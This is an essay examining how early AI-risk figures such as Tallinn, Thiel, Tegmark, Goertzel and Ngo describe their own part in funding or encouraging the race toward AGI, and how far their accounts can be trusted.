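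Jaan Tallinn, who calls Bostrom a friend, has also noticed a change. He said in 2026 that Bostrom seemed to have "pivoted" to worrying about whether humanity will meet its responsibility to develop something bigger than itself. Tallinn thought this was mostly misguided. He said that he grew up in the Soviet Union and is a little sceptical of lofty abstract ideas.

The early papers may have done harm by encouraging people to build superintelligence, but Bostrom has given a new reason to build it rather than withdrawing that encouragement.

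### Tallinn

Tallinn has said more about his own part than any other funder, and is the most openly unsure about it. He told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) that he had invested in AI companies because he feared the technology. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said. By then he thought the strategy had been doomed. "Plan A failed," he said, because people at the companies were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. The laboratories he had funded, including Anthropic, had just declined to sign his institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause.

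He told Semafor that when Anthropic started, he thought it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also worried that "this is proliferation", because one more competitor might speed everybody up. He led the funding round anyway. Two years later he still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, but he wasn't sure that it or anyone else should be building such models. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train a model.

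In 2024 he defended the investments again on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. He said he wanted to have a voice in the companies and keep out investors who don't care, but without accelerating the companies, which was why he was "always like a small investor". This is true of DeepMind, where he ended up with about 1 percent, but hard to reconcile with his leading Anthropic's first round of $124 million. He may have meant that others would have put up the money if he hadn't, but in that case he could claim only to have changed who owned the shares.

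Tallinn's voice at Anthropic hasn't had much effect either. In 2024, Hsu asked him whether he went to Anthropic's offices and yelled at Amodei to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work. When he returned to Manifold in April 2026, Anthropic had recently held back a powerful model called Mythos, and Hsu asked whether he had played a part in that decision. Tallinn said he hadn't directly. He said each stakeholder had less and less say as the company grew, and things moved too fast to follow from out of town.

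He has given different accounts of why he isn't on Anthropic's board. In 2026 he said he had refused a seat because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 he told Semafor that he had wanted somebody he trusted to take a seat, and had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI. Both accounts may be true, but staying off the board is an odd choice for someone who wants a voice in the company.

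In the 2026 interview, Tallinn said Hassabis had planned for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, stop at some point, and use that lead to make AI safer. He said the plan stopped working once OpenAI came along, followed by Anthropic and xAI. Tallinn was explaining why no company can slow down alone, and he didn't dwell on having funded one of those three companies himself.

When an interviewer raised the effect of money spent on AI safety, he answered that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that it is much easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good or bad. A lot of technical safety research had turned out to help make AI more capable. His answer was honest but came late, because someone who believed it in 2021 would have had a good reason not to put money into a new AI company without knowing whether it would do good or harm.

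He also mentioned a motive that has nothing to do with safety. For the first ten years or so, he said, working on AI risk was "so interesting and fascinating". He talked to philosophers and took part in crazy-sounding start-ups that were making surprising progress. He says it is now just a job, and that he would be happier dancing and writing software.

Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, has been more guarded. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then one of the foundation's two heads, said that Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worry about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI in general. Berger wouldn't say whether Nielsen was right, or whether the effect was bad, but he complained that he hadn't seen effective altruists grapple with the idea.

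### Thiel

Peter Thiel thinks Yudkowsky's circle let him down. A blogger transcribed part of his Oxford Union talk in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Thiel recalled that when he got involved, around 2003, the story people told about AI was still "a positive utopian one". They thought a machine smarter than any human would be somewhat dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work, but they wanted to build it sooner.

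When he met many of the same people again in 2015, they didn't seem to be pushing AI as they had before. He thought the institute had turned into an "escapist Burning Man camp" and gone from transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits) to something Luddite. He took "Death with Dignity" as confirmation of this change.

The phrase "second thoughts" in the title is the blogger's. In the passage the blogger transcribed, Thiel regrets that the people he funded stopped wanting a race to build AGI. He doesn't apologise for the money, wish he had kept it, or complain about the race.

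Thiel's dates are a little off. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003, a period he remembers as utopian, and he spoke at the 2009 conference where Anna Salamon warned of extinction. He could have heard the warning for years without taking much notice, since his own biggest fear in 2009 was that the Singularity would take too long. His memory is therefore good evidence of how the danger-and-remedy framing sounded to a rich man who wanted the Singularity soon. He seems to have taken in the promise of a remedy and treated the danger as an engineering problem.

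### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others. In a LessWrong post about the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, he wrote that people in AI safety have increasingly split into two camps. Those in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They say superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism or China or a lack of regulation, so their own company or country had better build it. Those in Camp B say that nobody should race to it, because it could lead to extinction, tyranny or the loss of human control.

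He adds that the camps want different laws. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, with no superintelligence until someone can show that it meets them. This could delay superintelligence for a very long time, but it wouldn't ban it permanently.

Tegmark cites the signatories of two public statements as evidence for the split. People from both camps, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The 2025 statement called for broad support from scientists and the public before anyone develops superintelligence. Tegmark says he personally invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign it, and none did. But he doesn't think company money fully explains who belongs to which camp. One person at a top company told him they would have signed if they hadn't been afraid for their career.

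The two camps are useful for describing a disagreement about policy but less useful as history, because people have moved between them. In 2017 Tegmark himself was pleased that OpenAI existed, and OpenAI is one of the clearest products of Camp A's reasoning. He doesn't discuss this in his post.

One effective altruist who read the post concluded that most of the movement belonged to Camp A, and said he hardly thought of himself as a member any more. Someone answered him with a poll of 39 forum users. In it, 13 percent wanted AGI never to be built, 26 percent wanted a pause now, and 21 percent wanted a pause after some particular event or threshold. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American laboratory. He replied that the people with money and influence hadn't voted. He had a point, because a mostly cautious movement can still have its biggest effect through a few donors and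 founders who aren't cautious.

### Goertzel

Ben Goertzel, who was for a while head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, thinks the fear of AGI is itself the problem. He argues that alarm will either drive AGI underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or lead to rules that hand it to a small elite. He says the alarmists may leave the field to people who don't care about safety by treating a good outcome as impossible. He accuses Yudkowsky of swinging for decades between "only I can build safe AGI" and "anyone who builds AGI will kill everyone".

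He describes his own part with some pride and no regrets. He says his edited book popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", and he has organised a yearly research conference on AGI since 2006. A more cautious person might count both among the causes of the race, but he believes the race will end well if enough people take part. He also runs a project to build AGI and another to spread it widely, so he would lose a good deal if governments accepted Yudkowsky's advice.

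Two of his remarks matter more for the charge against the early writers. He says Yudkowsky had already discussed every idea in *Superintelligence*, and more thoroughly. If he is even roughly right, Yudkowsky deserves some of the credit or blame for the book's effect on Altman and Musk. He also hesitated to review *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because a reply might draw more attention to the book than it deserved. So he accepts that attacking an idea can spread it, a risk his opponents could also have considered when they wrote about AGI.

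### A vote from the past

Richard Ngo, who belongs to a younger generation, is the hardest on himself. While writing *What just happened?*, he went back to an old LessWrong post in which Adam Shimi had criticised OpenAI, and found that he had "strong-downvoted" it, meaning his downvote carried extra weight. He thinks he did it because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He writes that he feels "quite viscerally horrified" at how sycophantic he used to be.

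Richard Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI in 2021. When Sam Altman told him that faster progress would be good for safety, Ngo flinched from the thought that he might have to stop believing what Altman said. This was partly because of Altman's manner, which Ngo calls an "earnestness field".

Ngo says people should choose as if many others would copy their choice, which would make it harder to join a bad organisation to soften the harm. They should also say in advance which beliefs their decision depends on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false. He compares people who make clever arguments about their marginal effect to an investor who knows the market is a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts.

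Others kept quiet for similar reasons. In the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's tweet, one participant, apparently Salamon, admitted to having once acted as if there were a "benevolent conspiracy" of people who knew which conversations would help. She had come to doubt that it existed. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years wrote that they had been "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times" over whether the company was increasing the danger. Another participant still thought nobody should discuss that question in public.

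### How far to believe them

Anyone who believes that AGI will decide the fate of the world has a reason to exaggerate their part in it, even a shameful part, because it is more flattering to have doomed humanity than to have written essays that made no difference. Ngo recommends erring toward overestimating one's influence, since a person who underestimates it will be careless with it. That is sensible advice for someone deciding what to do next, but it would lead a historian to overstate how much the early writers mattered.

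The early writers also have good reasons to play down their influence. Tallinn has investments to defend, and Yudkowsky has a cause. A researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who had seen OpenAI from the inside and thought badly of it felt constrained and conflicted about speaking. The researcher had such a conflict, having gone to work for a rival. The people who know most may therefore be missing from the public record.

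Tallinn pointed out in 2026 that the founders' own confessions of fear also help them recruit, which is a further problem with treating the confessions as evidence. He is fairly sure that many of the founders mean what they say. But an AI company needs talented staff, and many of them understand that AI could get out of hand and are more willing to follow a leader who admits it. He suggests that Mark Zuckerberg had to pay so much for researchers partly because he dismisses the risk.

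Memories also change as people repeat them. One LessWrong commenter asserted that "by his own admission" Yudkowsky had mainly helped OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence and made things worse. Another vaguely remembered him saying things like that, but could offer only a tweet blaming Musk as an example. Yudkowsky may well have made such an admission somewhere, but that tweet is poor evidence of it.

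I would give most weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, such as Tallinn calling Anthropic "proliferation", and to records that nobody has been able to revise. Ngo had forgotten his vote until he saw it on the website, so although the vote itself is certain, the motive he now gives for it is a guess about a past self he no longer likes.

Even a perfectly honest Yudkowsky can't tell us how his writing affected Altman. That evidence has to come from readers, and Tallinn is the best witness among them. In 2007 or 2008, while looking for something to do after Skype, he came across Yudkowsky's essays. He wrote his own software to put them in order, kept reading, and emailed Yudkowsky. They talked for four hours at a restaurant in San Francisco's airport in March 2009, and Tallinn came away convinced that this would be the most important subject in the world. This is how an attention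 hazard would look to a reader affected by it. The evidence doesn't depend only on his recent memory, because in 2011 GiveWell recorded his account of how he came to the subject, ten years before he led Anthropic's first funding round.
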